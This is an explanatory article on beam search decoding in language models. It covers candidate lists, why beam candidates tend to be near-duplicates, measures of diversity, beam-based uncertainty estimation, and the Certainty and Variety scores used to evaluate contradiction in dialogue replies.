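# Beam size, certainty and variety in neural text generation

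## How beam search produces a list of candidate texts

Beam search generates text from a language model, a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. It builds several texts side by side, one word at a time, and at every step keeps only the few most probable. The number it keeps is the beam size, B, which many papers call the beam width. It then returns a ranked list of finished texts, the candidate list, which papers often call an n-best list. Bruce Lowerre developed the method for a speech recognizer named Harpy in a 1976 dissertation, and it later became a standard tool in machine translation. Chatbots now mostly use random sampling instead, but researchers still use beam search when they want several high-probability texts from one input.

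A wider beam discards fewer promising texts during the search, but it takes more computation, roughly in proportion to B, and does not always produce a better list. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022) put yes-or-no questions to dialogue models in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*. As the beam widened, the list became more likely to contain at least one reply consistent with the conversation, but the share of consistent replies fell towards the 50% expected by chance. The extra candidates also tend to be near-copies of the ones already there.

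### From next-token probabilities to the probability of a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are all positive and sum to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write a text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

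The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability. Multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on:

$$P(w_1 \ldots w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1 \ldots w_{t-1})$$

These probabilities also depend on the input, such as the question or the sentence to translate. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) calculate a sentence's probability by hand in their chapter on an older kind of model, which predicts each word from only the previous one. The probability of "I want English food" is 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031, where the last factor is the probability that the sentence ends there.

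That is already a tiny number for four words, and longer texts have even smaller probabilities. Two hundred tokens with a probability of 0.01 each give 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is too small for an ordinary 64-bit number to hold, so the computer rounds it to zero, and all texts this improbable get the same score. Programs therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger probability always has a larger logarithm, so the ranking of texts stays the same. In natural logarithms, the four-word sentence comes to −1.39 − 1.11 − 6.81 − 0.69 − 0.39 = −10.39, and the two-hundred-token text to −921. These sums are called log-probabilities, and their unit is the nat. They are always zero or negative, and closer to zero means more probable.

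### The search

There are far too many possible texts to score them all and take the best. Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it could write about 10²²⁵ different texts of 50 tokens. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, picture these texts as a tree. The root is the input, and each branch adds one token. Each path from the root spells out a text, whose log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Every practical method explores only a small part of this tree.

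The cheapest way is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step and never looks back. Beam search follows B paths at once:

1. Run the model on the input and keep the B most probable first tokens. These are the first prefixes.
2. Run the model on each kept prefix, and extend each prefix by every possible next token.
3. Score each extension by adding the new token's log-probability to the total for its prefix.
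4. Pool the extensions of all the prefixes, keep the B with the highest totals, and drop the rest.
5. Set aside any text that has reached the model's end-of-text token. Go back to step 2 until enough texts are complete or the length limit arrives, then rank the results.

With B = 1 this is greedy decoding. Most of the method's distinctive behaviour comes from step 4, where the prefixes compete with each other, so one prefix can supply all B survivors and another none. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that a text has to keep a competitive running total at every depth, so a text that scores badly early on is dropped however well its later tokens would have scored.

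In step 2, a program needs only the top B next tokens from each prefix, because no prefix can have more than B extensions among the best B overall. This shortcut appears in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026), and for a beam of 10 it leaves 100 extensions to compare instead of 320,000. Most of the computation goes into running the model on B prefixes at every step.

Stopping rules vary between programs. Some stop once they have a set number of complete texts. Cooper and colleagues need continuations of a fixed length, so they run a fixed number of steps and discard any text that ends early.

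### A tree small enough to check by hand

Suppose a model can start a text with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4). After A, the next token is x (0.4), y (0.35) or z (0.25). After B, it is x (0.9) or y (0.1). Every text stops after two tokens, so there are five possible texts.

| Text | Probability | Log-probability | Greedy | Beam of 2 | Beam of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bx | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | −1.02 | | 1st | 1st |
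| Ax | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | −1.43 | returned | 2nd | 2nd |
| Ay | 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 | −1.56 | | | 3rd |
| Az | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | −1.90 | | | 4th |
| By | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | −3.22 | | | |

Greedy decoding chooses A, because 0.6 beats 0.4, then x, and ends at Ax with probability 0.24. It drops B before reaching the almost certain token that follows it. A beam of 2 keeps both A and B, compares all five extensions, and finds Bx at 0.36. A beam of 4 returns Bx, Ax, Ay and Az, three of which start with A. This tree has only five possible texts, so there is little else to return, but candidates from real models also share beginnings, even though many other texts are possible.

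Hugging Face's *How to generate text* (2020), a widely used tutorial, gives an example of the same problem in English words. Greedy decoding writes "The nice woman" (0.20), while a beam of 2 finds "The dog has" (0.36). But beam search can also find the same text as greedy decoding, or a less probable one, so the tutorial's claim that it will "always" find a more probable text is too strong. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.55 or B with probability 0.45. A's best continuation has probability 0.3, for a total of 0.165, while B has two continuations of 0.5 each, for 0.225 apiece. A beam of 2 keeps the two texts that start with B and drops the one greedy decoding would follow. If the dropped text then had a third token with probability 1, and each of the kept texts had ten equally likely third tokens, greedy decoding would finish at 0.165 and the beam at 0.0225.

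Such cases are possible but don't seem to be the norm. According to the review of earlier work in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), beams of about 3 to 5 typically find texts that are considerably more probable than those from greedy decoding, and they also do better on the task. Xiao and Zhu likewise consider a beam size of 2 to 5 usually enough.

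### Sampling

Greedy decoding and beam search are deterministic, so the same model and input give the same output every time. Sampling draws each next token at random according to its probability. On the small tree it would write Bx 36 percent of the time, Ax 24 percent, and By 4 percent. Sampling several times gives a list. Each draw is independent, so the same text can come up again, and two draws from this tree would match about one time in four. Beam search can't return the same sequence of tokens twice, because each sequence is a separate path through the tree.

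Plain sampling can produce strange sentences because a large vocabulary holds so many odd, improbable tokens that together they come up fairly often. Common variants make such tokens less likely to be chosen. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus (or top-p) sampling draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen p. Temperature sampling divides the scores by a constant before softmax; in Jurafsky and Martin's example, a constant of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59.

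Which method people choose depends mostly on how much the input determines the output. Beam search does well in translation, where the output has to say what the original says. Jurafsky and Martin report that people prefer sampled text for open-ended writing. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, adds that beam search works best when the output's length is fairly predictable, as in translation and summarization, and less well in dialogue and stories.

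### Beam size and list length are separate choices

The beam size B is the number of partial texts the search keeps at each step. The list length n is the number of finished texts it returns. People often set B and n equal, which makes them easy to confuse.

The number of texts returned, n, need not equal the beam size, B. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), a study in which the model answers a query with the four-digit code of a document, uses a beam of 25 and returns only 5 codes. Hugging Face's software requires n to be no larger than B, but this limit is a convention. Cooper and colleagues skip the pruning at the last step and return every extension they have scored, which can produce 800 texts with their beam of 20 and 40 possible next tokens per prefix.

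Raising B changes which texts the search finds, whereas raising n only returns more texts from the existing ranking. On the small tree, raising B from 1 to 2 changes the top text from Ax to Bx. Going from B = n = 2 to B = n = 4 adds Ay and Az, but this change comes entirely from n, because a beam of 4 cut to two candidates returns Bx and Ax, just as the beam of 2 does.

When a study raises B and n together, its results are hard to compare with those of other studies, because a longer list has more chances to contain something good even if the search is no better. This affects the central finding on dialogue models. Sato and colleagues took 10 replies from a beam of 10, then widened the beam up to 40 and scored the resulting lists. They gave no separate n for the wider beams, so the lists presumably grew along with the beam. Separating the two effects would take little compute. A single run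 at B = 40 contains the lists for every n from 1 to 40, and a few more runs at other beam sizes with n fixed would show the effect of the beam itself.

### What a candidate list is for

The most common use of the list is to take only the top text, in which case n is 1 and the other B − 1 paths only help to find it. Sato and colleagues intended the list for a filter, a second program that removes replies that contradict the conversation, so that the system can answer with one of the rest. A reranker reorders the list by some other quality, such as relevance, and takes the new top text. Neither can produce a good reply that the list doesn't contain, and a reranker is of little use if only one acceptable reply survives the filter.

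Some applications show the user several candidates, which is useful only if the candidates differ. *BEAR* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, uses a beam of 10 and recommends the top 5 or 10 items. It notes that an item the user would have liked can drop out early because its first tokens scored poorly, even if its overall probability is high. In translation, OpenNMT's *Decoding features* describes how a user can fix the opening words and get back several alternatives, for example five, for what comes next.

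Cooper and colleagues, by contrast, want near-copies in the list. They estimate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage from its training data, allowing for small changes, by adding up the probabilities of all the candidates that nearly match it. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the exact wording has a probability of 0.143 under a version of Llama 1, and counting two close variants raises the total to 0.358.

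A list can also help estimate how unsure a model is of its answer. The usual approach samples several answers and measures how far they disagree with the one given. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, noticed that for short answers 30 to 50 percent of the samples were duplicates, and used beam candidates instead, weighting each by its share of the list's total probability:

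$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(1 - s_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of candidate $i$ and $s_i$ is its similarity to the given answer, from 0 to 1. In the small tree, the estimate is accurate when the beam covers most of the total probability. If Bx is the answer and any other text counts as completely different, the true uncertainty is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The beam of 2 covers 0.60 of the total probability and gives an estimate of 0.40, which is badly overconfident. The beam of 4 covers 0.96 and gives 0.625.

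Fadeeva and colleagues prove a general version of this: with ten candidates, the beam estimate is guaranteed to have a smaller expected error than ten samples if the list covers more than about 84 percent of the probability. Only 22.7 percent of the trivia questions they checked met this condition. The condition is stricter than necessary, and the beam estimates did better than sampling overall in their experiments. However, those experiments used short answers, and coverage falls for longer texts. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022), a beam of 1,000 covered at least 40 percent of the probability for nearly every sentence in the grammar-correction tests, but much less in translation.

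## Checking how alike the candidates are, and why

Unless the answer is only a few words long, the texts in a beam search list tend to be near-copies of one another. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation*, give examples from a dialogue model they trained on film subtitles. For the input "As the joint chief of the eight clans, you should do something," every reply they show from ordinary beam search begins "If you want to fight, you must go to the" and then names a temple, a police station or a palace. They call this a long-recognized problem, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes near-duplicates as the normal result of standard beam search.

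Beam search candidates tend to be alike for two reasons. The most probable texts under a model are usually variants of one text, so even a perfect search would return near-copies. Beam search also drops alternatives early, often before it reaches the words that would have set them apart.

### One prefix fills the beam

Most survivors of a beam search descend from one high-scoring prefix. Suppose the leading prefix in a beam of 10 is 3 nats ahead of the second. If ten of the tokens that could follow the leading prefix each have a probability above 5 percent, each lowers its score by less than 3 nats. All ten extensions then outrank every extension of the second prefix, even one that continues with a probability of 1. After that step, all ten candidates begin with the same prefix, and the search can't return to the others.

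Smaller leads have the same effect more slowly. Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Beam Search for Large Language Models Using Trie-Based Decoding* that most beams converge on a dominant path. Their method saves memory by storing shared beginnings only once. With a beam of 15 on news summaries, it cut the memory per token from 19.95 to 1.55 megabytes in the language model Phi-3.5-mini. Much of that saving comes from the input article, which ordinary software copies for every beam, so the saving overstates how much the outputs overlap.

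Once close variants are in the beam, they tend to stay there together. *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices* (Xu, Jonnalagadda and Durrett, 2021) gives the example of two news summaries, one beginning "A Cardiff recycling company has gone into" and the other "A Cardiff waste management company has gone into". The model assigns nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next, so the gap between their scores stays roughly constant and both can stay in the beam. In the paper's tests, when two prefixes ended in the same four tokens, the model's most probable next four tokens also matched 71.2 percent of the time.

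### Why a perfect search returns near-copies too

Suppose that a model's most probable reply is text A, and that the best reply with a different meaning, text B, is 2 nats behind it. That makes text A about 7.4 times as probable. Suppose also that text A has ten places where a near-synonym would fit, and that each substitution costs 0.5 nats, which multiplies the probability by 0.61. If the costs simply add up, the number of variants at each distance from text A is the number of ways to choose that many places out of ten:

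| Substitutions | Variants of text A | Nats behind text A | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 2 | 45 | 1.0 | 56 |
| 3 | 120 | 1.5 | 176 |
| 4 | 210 | 2.0 (level with text B) | 386 |

So 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 versions of text A outrank text B. An exact search for the 100 most probable texts would return the 56 versions with at most two substitutions and 44 of the 120 with three. It would not return text B or any other text that differs from text A in meaning.

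Real substitutions don't all lower the probability by the same amount, and some words constrain others, but the count grows quickly under any similar assumptions. With twenty places instead of ten, 1,351 versions of text A come before text B. Longer texts have more such places. This fits a finding by Shao and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, that the candidates for long dialogue replies were mostly identical even with a large beam, so reranking helped only with short replies.

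If text B has ten replaceable words of its own, text B and its variants hold 12 percent of the two families' combined probability. Ten random draws from the two families would include some version of text B about 72 percent of the time. Beam search leaves it out because it ranks each text individually, and many versions of text A rank above every version of text B.

### Why real beam search loses text B even sooner

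The perfect search at least compares finished texts, while beam search has to choose among prefixes. Suppose text B falls its 2 nats behind in its opening words, before the first of the ten places. After three places, text A's prefix has eight versions, all within 1.5 nats of the leader, so text B is ninth in a beam of 10. After the fourth place, 15 versions are ahead of it and it drops out. A beam of 100 drops text B after the ninth place, when 130 versions are ahead, so ten times the computation keeps it for only five more places.

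Shaham and Levy (2021), in *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, point out that beam search prunes by rank and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The cut can therefore also be arbitrary when the model is unsure, because the last prefix kept may be almost as probable as the first one dropped. If the model is confident, the best prefix dominates, but the search still fills the rest of the beam with weak alternatives.

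Xu and colleagues found that most of the tokens a beam search explored ended up in no finished text. The share was 71.3 percent with a beam of 16 on news summaries, and between 54.0 and 63.3 percent with a beam of 8 on three translation tasks. Many of the discarded prefixes were only slightly less probable than the ones the search kept.

*Best-k Search Algorithm for Neural Text Generation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) shows one such loss. The task was to write a question whose answer is Hillsboro, given a passage about the Oregon city. A person had written "What city is Intel located in?" Beam search kept openings that led to questions about the state's fifth-largest city. It pruned "Which Oregon city is", which the model would have continued with "home to Intel".

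### Measuring how alike the candidates are

Reading a few lists is the quickest check, but comparing two models or two beam sizes takes a number. Researchers use four main kinds.

**Distinct n-grams per word.** An n-gram is a run of consecutive words, such as a single word or a word pair. To keep n for the list length, the formulas below use k for the length of the run. The measure counts the different runs in the whole list and divides by the number of words:

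$$\text{Distinct-}k = \frac{\text{number of different } k\text{-word runs in the list}}{\text{total number of words in the list}}$$

**N-gram entropy.** This also takes into account how often each run occurs. If the run $w$ occurs $F(w)$ times in the list, then

$$\text{Ent-}k = -\sum_{w} p(w)\ln p(w), \qquad p(w) = \frac{F(w)}{\sum_{w'} F(w')}$$

It is highest when all the runs are equally common, and it falls when a few of them dominate.

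**Pairwise similarity.** This scores every pair of candidates with some similarity function $s$ and takes the average:

$$\text{Similarity} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} s(y_i, y_j)$$

Self-BLEU is the most common way to measure how alike the candidates are. It is based on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. *A Survey of Natural Language Generation* (2021) defines self-BLEU as the average of the scores each text in a set gets when compared with all the others, so a lower value means a more diverse set.

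**Embedding similarity.** This is pairwise similarity with a different $s$. A neural network turns each text into a vector (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$s(y_i, y_j) = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert \, \lVert v_j \rVert}$$

Three lists, each with two candidates, show how the word-based measures behave. Every candidate has four words, and "overlap" is the share of one candidate's words that also occur in the other.

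| List | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Ent-1 (nats) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the bank is shut", twice | 4/8 = 0.50 | 3/8 = 0.38 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| "the bank is shut", "the bank is open" | 5/8 = 0.63 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 1.56 | 0.75 |
| "the bank is shut", "they have closed already" | 8/8 = 1.00 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 2.08 | 0 |

The second list holds two opposite statements but scores almost the same as an exact repetition. The third list makes the same statement twice and gets the best possible score on every measure. Embeddings ought to do better. Suppose, with invented vectors, that "the bank is shut" is (1, 0), "they have closed already" is (0.96, 0.28) and "the bank is open" is (0.6, 0.8). The paraphrase then has a similarity of 0.96 to the first sentence, and the opposite statement has 0.6. However, real embedding models often place a sentence and its opposite close together because they share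 a topic.

Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models*, note that Distinct-k gives every run of words the same weight however often it occurs. For example, if two four-word texts have no words in common, a list with nine copies of one and a single copy of the other has a Distinct-1 of 0.2, and so does a list with five copies of each. Entropy differs between the lists, at 1.71 nats for the first and 2.08 for the second. But entropy still measures only wording, as does self-BLEU. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) points out that a model producing random words would have a perfect self-BLEU.

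Measures that compare meaning do better than measures that compare wording when tested against human and model judgments. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, built sets of texts with more and less varied content. People's ratings separated the two groups, but the count of distinct n-grams did not. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports a similar test on 200 sets of sentences, comparing original sets with paraphrased ones that were less diverse in content. An embedding-based measure told the two apart better than self-BLEU did, and the embedding-based measures also agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments.

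None of these measures reflects the quality of the candidates. In Xu and colleagues' tests on news summaries, sampling at a temperature of 1.5 produced the most distinct word pairs of any basic method, but it also produced 1.4 grammar errors per hundred tokens, compared with 0.3 for beam search.

### What a wider beam adds

Xu and colleagues generated summaries of 100 news articles in several ways. These are the averages per article:

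| Method | Summaries | Distinct words | Distinct word pairs | Self-BLEU (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 22 | 23 | 100 |
| Beam of 20 | 20 | 42 | 61 | 87 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.8 | 20 | 124 | 237 | 57 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 20 | 143 | 273 | 50 |

Going from one summary to a beam of 20 adds 20 new words and 38 new word pairs. That is about one new word and two new pairs for each extra summary, which is what replacing a single word produces, because a new word in the middle of a sentence forms one new pair with the word before it and another with the word after it. Translation candidates were even more alike, with beams of 12 having a self-BLEU of 95 from Chinese to English and 93 from French to English.

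They then widened the beam for summaries from 16 to 32, 64 and 128. Each doubling added few new word pairs, and they concluded that a larger beam is not an effective way to get more diverse texts.

The example with text A helps to explain why. The first 11 candidates are text A itself and the ten variants with one substitution each, so they already contain all ten substitutes. The next 165 candidates only recombine the same words, and if no two of the ten places are next to each other, they add no new word pairs either. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of places, but the number of words available grows only linearly.

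This also makes Distinct-k misleading for comparing lists of different lengths. If text A has 30 different words, the first 11 candidates contain 40 different words out of 330, or 12 percent. All 176 candidates contain the same 40 words out of 5,280, or 0.8 percent. The score falls by a factor of 16 even though the list has lost no distinct words. Comparisons between beam sizes should either use the same number of candidates from each beam or report the raw count of distinct n-grams.

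Li and Jurafsky (2016), in *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation*, give an early measure of variety in very long lists. They translated from English to German with a beam of 200. Each completed translation left the beam and made room for another, so the final lists averaged about 2,500 candidates. Distinct words made up 0.54 percent of all the words in a list, and distinct word pairs 1.55 percent. If the translations averaged 25 words, a list would contain roughly 340 different words and 970 different pairs, and the extra candidates would add only about one new word for every eight translations.

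Human translations give a sense of how different translations of one sentence could reasonably be. Xu, Xiong and colleagues used a test set in which each English sentence has several human translations into German. In a set of eleven human translations, the number of distinct n-grams, averaged over single words, pairs and triples, was 36.9 percent of the number of words. For ten translations from beam search, it was 15.4 percent. The sets are nearly the same size, so list length can't explain the difference.

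A wider beam can still be useful as a pool to choose from. Ippolito and colleagues found that ten texts picked from a beam of 100 are more varied than the ten from a beam of 10.

Widening the beam can also make the outputs for different inputs more alike, which is separate from similarity within one list. In the image-captioning tests of *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019), wider beams produced fewer distinct captions and fewer distinct words across all the images. A measure computed over a whole test set can therefore change for reasons unrelated to how alike the candidates for any one input are.

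### Short answers, where sampling gives more duplicates

For very short outputs, the comparison reverses, and beam search gives more varied candidates than sampling. A name or a year leaves little room for rewording, so the second-best text is usually a different answer, which the beam finds straight away. Sampling often repeats the same answer, since one with a probability of 0.7 comes up in about seven of every ten draws.

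Fadeeva and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from the model Gemma 3 4B. Among answers of two to four tokens, 30 to 50 percent were duplicates. The share fell to about 17 percent for answers of eight tokens or more.

Their beam estimate of a model's uncertainty can go wrong when the list covers too little of the total probability, as it did on the small tree with a beam of 2. Let $m$ be the share of the total probability that the list covers, and let $\mu_{in}$ and $\mu_{out}$ be the average disagreement with the given answer inside and outside the list, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error of the beam estimate is then $(1-m)\,|\mu_{in}-\mu_{out}|$. The typical error from averaging M random samples is $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the disagreement scores. The beam does better when

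$$(1-m)\,|\mu_{in}-\mu_{out}| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

To get a condition that depends only on $m$, Fadeeva and colleagues substitute the largest possible values, 1 for the difference and 0.5 for $\sigma$. This gives $m > 1 - 1/(2\sqrt{M})$. For ten candidates the threshold is 0.842, hence the 84 percent figure.

That threshold is too low to guarantee that the beam estimate is more accurate than sampling. Using the largest difference is safe because it maximizes the beam's error, but using the largest $\sigma$ exaggerates the sampling error. Suppose a list covers 0.85 of the probability, every text in it agrees with the answer, and every text outside it disagrees. The true uncertainty is 0.15 and the beam estimate is 0, so the beam is off by 0.15. Ten samples would typically be off by only $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 10}$, or about 0.11.

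The argument can be repaired. A difference between the means inside and outside the list adds to the variance of the samples, so $\sigma^2$ is always at least $m(1-m)(\mu_{in}-\mu_{out})^2$. Putting this into the inequality gives $m > M/(M+1)$, about 0.909 for ten candidates. Even for answers of up to three tokens, only 30 to 40 percent of the trivia questions passed the 0.842 threshold, so at most that many can pass the stricter one.

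The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Fadeeva and colleagues used six sets of questions: two where the model answers from memory (TriviaQA and Web Questions), two where it is given a passage or supporting text (CoQA and HotpotQA), and two with multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge). They ran six models, in each case comparing ten samples with a beam of 10. Their main score describes how well the uncertainty estimates pick out bad answers. It is 0 if rejecting the most uncertain answers works no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 if it removes the worst answers first. For the estimate based on average disagreement, the scores over the six question sets were:

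| Model | Ten samples | Beam of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruct | 0.327 | 0.355 |

The beam version scores higher for every model, though only three of the six gains are larger than the reported margins of error. The results across the whole study are more convincing than any single row. The researchers made the same change to four other uncertainty estimates, and the beam version did not score lower in any of the thirty comparisons. It did sometimes score lower on individual question sets. With the base version of Gemma on HotpotQA, for example, the score fell from 0.626 to 0.611.

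Most of the benefit seems to come from having distinct candidates rather than from weighting them by probability. In a smaller test on two models and two question sets, Fadeeva and colleagues gave all ten beam candidates equal weight. The scores were a little lower than with probability weighting in three of the four cases and higher in the fourth, and all four were still above those from ordinary sampling. The advantage over sampling disappears as answers get longer, and the two methods did about equally well from about seven tokens. Fadeeva and colleagues leave longer outputs as an open question.

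Sampling can also produce duplicates in texts of moderate length if the settings are restrictive enough. Xu, Xiong and colleagues generated ten questions for each passage in a reading-comprehension set. Beam search gave ten different questions, while nucleus sampling gave five at p = 0.5 and nine at p = 0.9. The share of distinct words was 40.2 percent for sampling at p = 0.5, 44.8 percent for beam search and 53.2 percent for sampling at p = 0.9. On news summaries, the sampled texts were far more diverse than those from beam search at both settings tried, p = 0.8 and 0.9. Sampled texts can also share their beginnings without being duplicates. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a study of systems that sample several candidates for each step of a solution, found that 25 to 50 percent of the generated tokens were common to several candidates.

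### Different strings and different meanings

Beam search guarantees only that no two candidates are the same sequence of tokens. Two different sequences can spell the same text if the vocabulary contains a word both whole and in pieces. More often, the texts differ slightly but mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "Paris, France". Ten candidates may therefore contain only one or two distinct answers.

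Counting unique strings can give a much higher figure than counting by meaning, as the Hillsboro passage shows. One set of ten sampled questions contained four different strings, but these asked only two different things: which city is the fifth-largest in Oregon, and which is the seat of Washington County. Xu, Xiong and colleagues also ran their own search method, which avoids beam search's step-by-step pruning. It returned twenty strings, all different, but they asked about only three things: 17 asked about the fifth-largest city, two about Intel and one about the nickname "Silicon Forest".

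Whether to count distinct strings or distinct meanings depends on what the candidates are for. Someone choosing between phrasings of a translation needs different strings, and near-synonyms may be what they want. A filter that removes replies contradicting the conversation needs candidates that differ in meaning, because if one reply contradicts an earlier statement, its close paraphrases will too.

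To count meanings, a program has to decide when two texts mean the same thing. Fadeeva and colleagues use a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so "Paris, France" counts as agreeing with "Paris". They also test semantic entropy, which groups the candidates by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. With the base version of Gemma, semantic entropy's average score rose from 0.401 with samples to 0.472 with beam candidates. Both approaches depend on the accuracy of the model that compares the texts. A list of ten candidates requires up to 45 comparisons, or 90 if the program checks each pair in both directions.

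## Scoring a list for acceptable replies: Certainty and Variety

Ten candidate replies can all differ in meaning and still include none worth sending. To measure how often this happens in dialogue, Sato and colleagues defined two scores for candidate lists, Certainty and Variety. They count a reply as acceptable if it doesn't contradict what the chatbot has already said. Both scores cover every reply in the list and ignore the ranking, because they describe the replies a filter could choose from.

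### The formulas on four lists

Certainty is the share of inputs whose list holds at least one acceptable reply. Variety is the average share of acceptable replies in the lists that hold at least one. Let $Q$ be the set of inputs, $n$ the list length, $g(q)$ the number of acceptable replies in the list for input $q$, and $Q'$ the inputs for which $g(q)$ is above zero. Then

$$\text{Certainty} = \frac{|Q'|}{|Q|}, \qquad \text{Variety} = \frac{1}{|Q'|}\sum_{q \in Q'} \frac{g(q)}{n}$$

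Suppose a chatbot has said in four conversations that it lives in Leeds, and someone then asks whether it lives in York. The acceptable answer is "no".

| Conversation | The ten replies | Acceptable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "No, I live in Leeds", ten times | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Ten different replies, all amounting to "no" | 10 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Four say "no", six say "yes" | 4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | All ten say "yes" | 0 | left out |

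Three of the four lists hold an acceptable reply, so Certainty is 3/4 = 0.75. Variety is (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.4)/3 = 0.8.

The name "Variety" is misleading because the score measures the share of replies that are acceptable, not how much they differ. Conversation 1 offers a single reply and conversation 2 offers ten, yet both lists score 1.0. Beam search can't return ten identical sequences, but a list of "No.", "No!" and eight similar replies would also score 1.0.

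Multiplying the two scores gives the share of acceptable replies over all the lists, including those that hold none:

$$\text{Certainty} \times \text{Variety} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{g(q)}{n}$$

Here that is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, or 24 acceptable replies out of 40. In information retrieval, this overall share would be the average precision of the lists. Sato (2024) argues in a doctoral thesis, *Automatic Evaluation of Consistency in Dialogue System Responses*, that splitting it in two shows how the acceptable replies are spread. A poster by Sato and colleagues compares two systems that each produce three lists of three replies. The first puts one acceptable reply in each list, for a Certainty of 1.0 and a Variety of 0.33. The second fills one list with acceptable replies and the other two with contradictions, for a Certainty of 0.33 and a Variety of 1.0. The overall share is one third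 for both, but a perfect filter could always find an acceptable reply in the first system's lists and only a third of the time in the second's.

Variety can fall when the lists get better. Suppose one reply in conversation 4 becomes acceptable and nothing else changes. Certainty rises to 1.0 and the overall share to 25/40, but Variety drops from 0.8 to (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.1)/4 = 0.625, because the average now includes conversation 4's weak list.

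List length also affects both scores. With n = 1, Variety is always 1.0, because a list of one that holds an acceptable reply holds nothing else. With n = 2, it can't go below 0.5. So some of the fall in Variety and some of the rise in Certainty would appear in any study that lengthens its lists, regardless of how the search works.

### Yes/no questions about what the model just said

Contradictions are hard to detect automatically in free conversation, so Sato and colleagues used questions with only two possible answers. They started from the telephone conversations in the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. For example, "Yeah, I'm in North Carolina" is paired with "I'm in North Carolina", which follows from it, and "I'm in South Carolina", which contradicts it.

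A program turned the second sentence of each pair into a question. It moved the first verb to the front or added "do", "does" or "did", swapped "I" and "you", and ended the sentence with a question mark. The dialogue model then received the first sentence as something it had just said, followed by the question from its partner. Confirmation questions, such as "Are you in North Carolina?", should get a "yes", and refutation questions, such as "Aren't you in South Carolina?", should get a "no". There were 2,000 of each. Earlier research had found that models contradict themselves mostly when they refer back to something already said, which these questions make them do.

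Five models answered the questions. Three were versions of Blender, with 400 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and two were versions of DialoGPT, with 345 million and 762 million. Sato and colleagues switched off the usual correction for length, so beam search ranked replies by their plain log-probability, which favours short ones.

To score the replies, they trained a classifier that sorts each one into "yes" or "no". Searching for those two words would miss the indirect answers that people and models also give, such as "Why not?" They built the classifier by further training the language model RoBERTa on Circa, a collection of yes/no questions with indirect answers.

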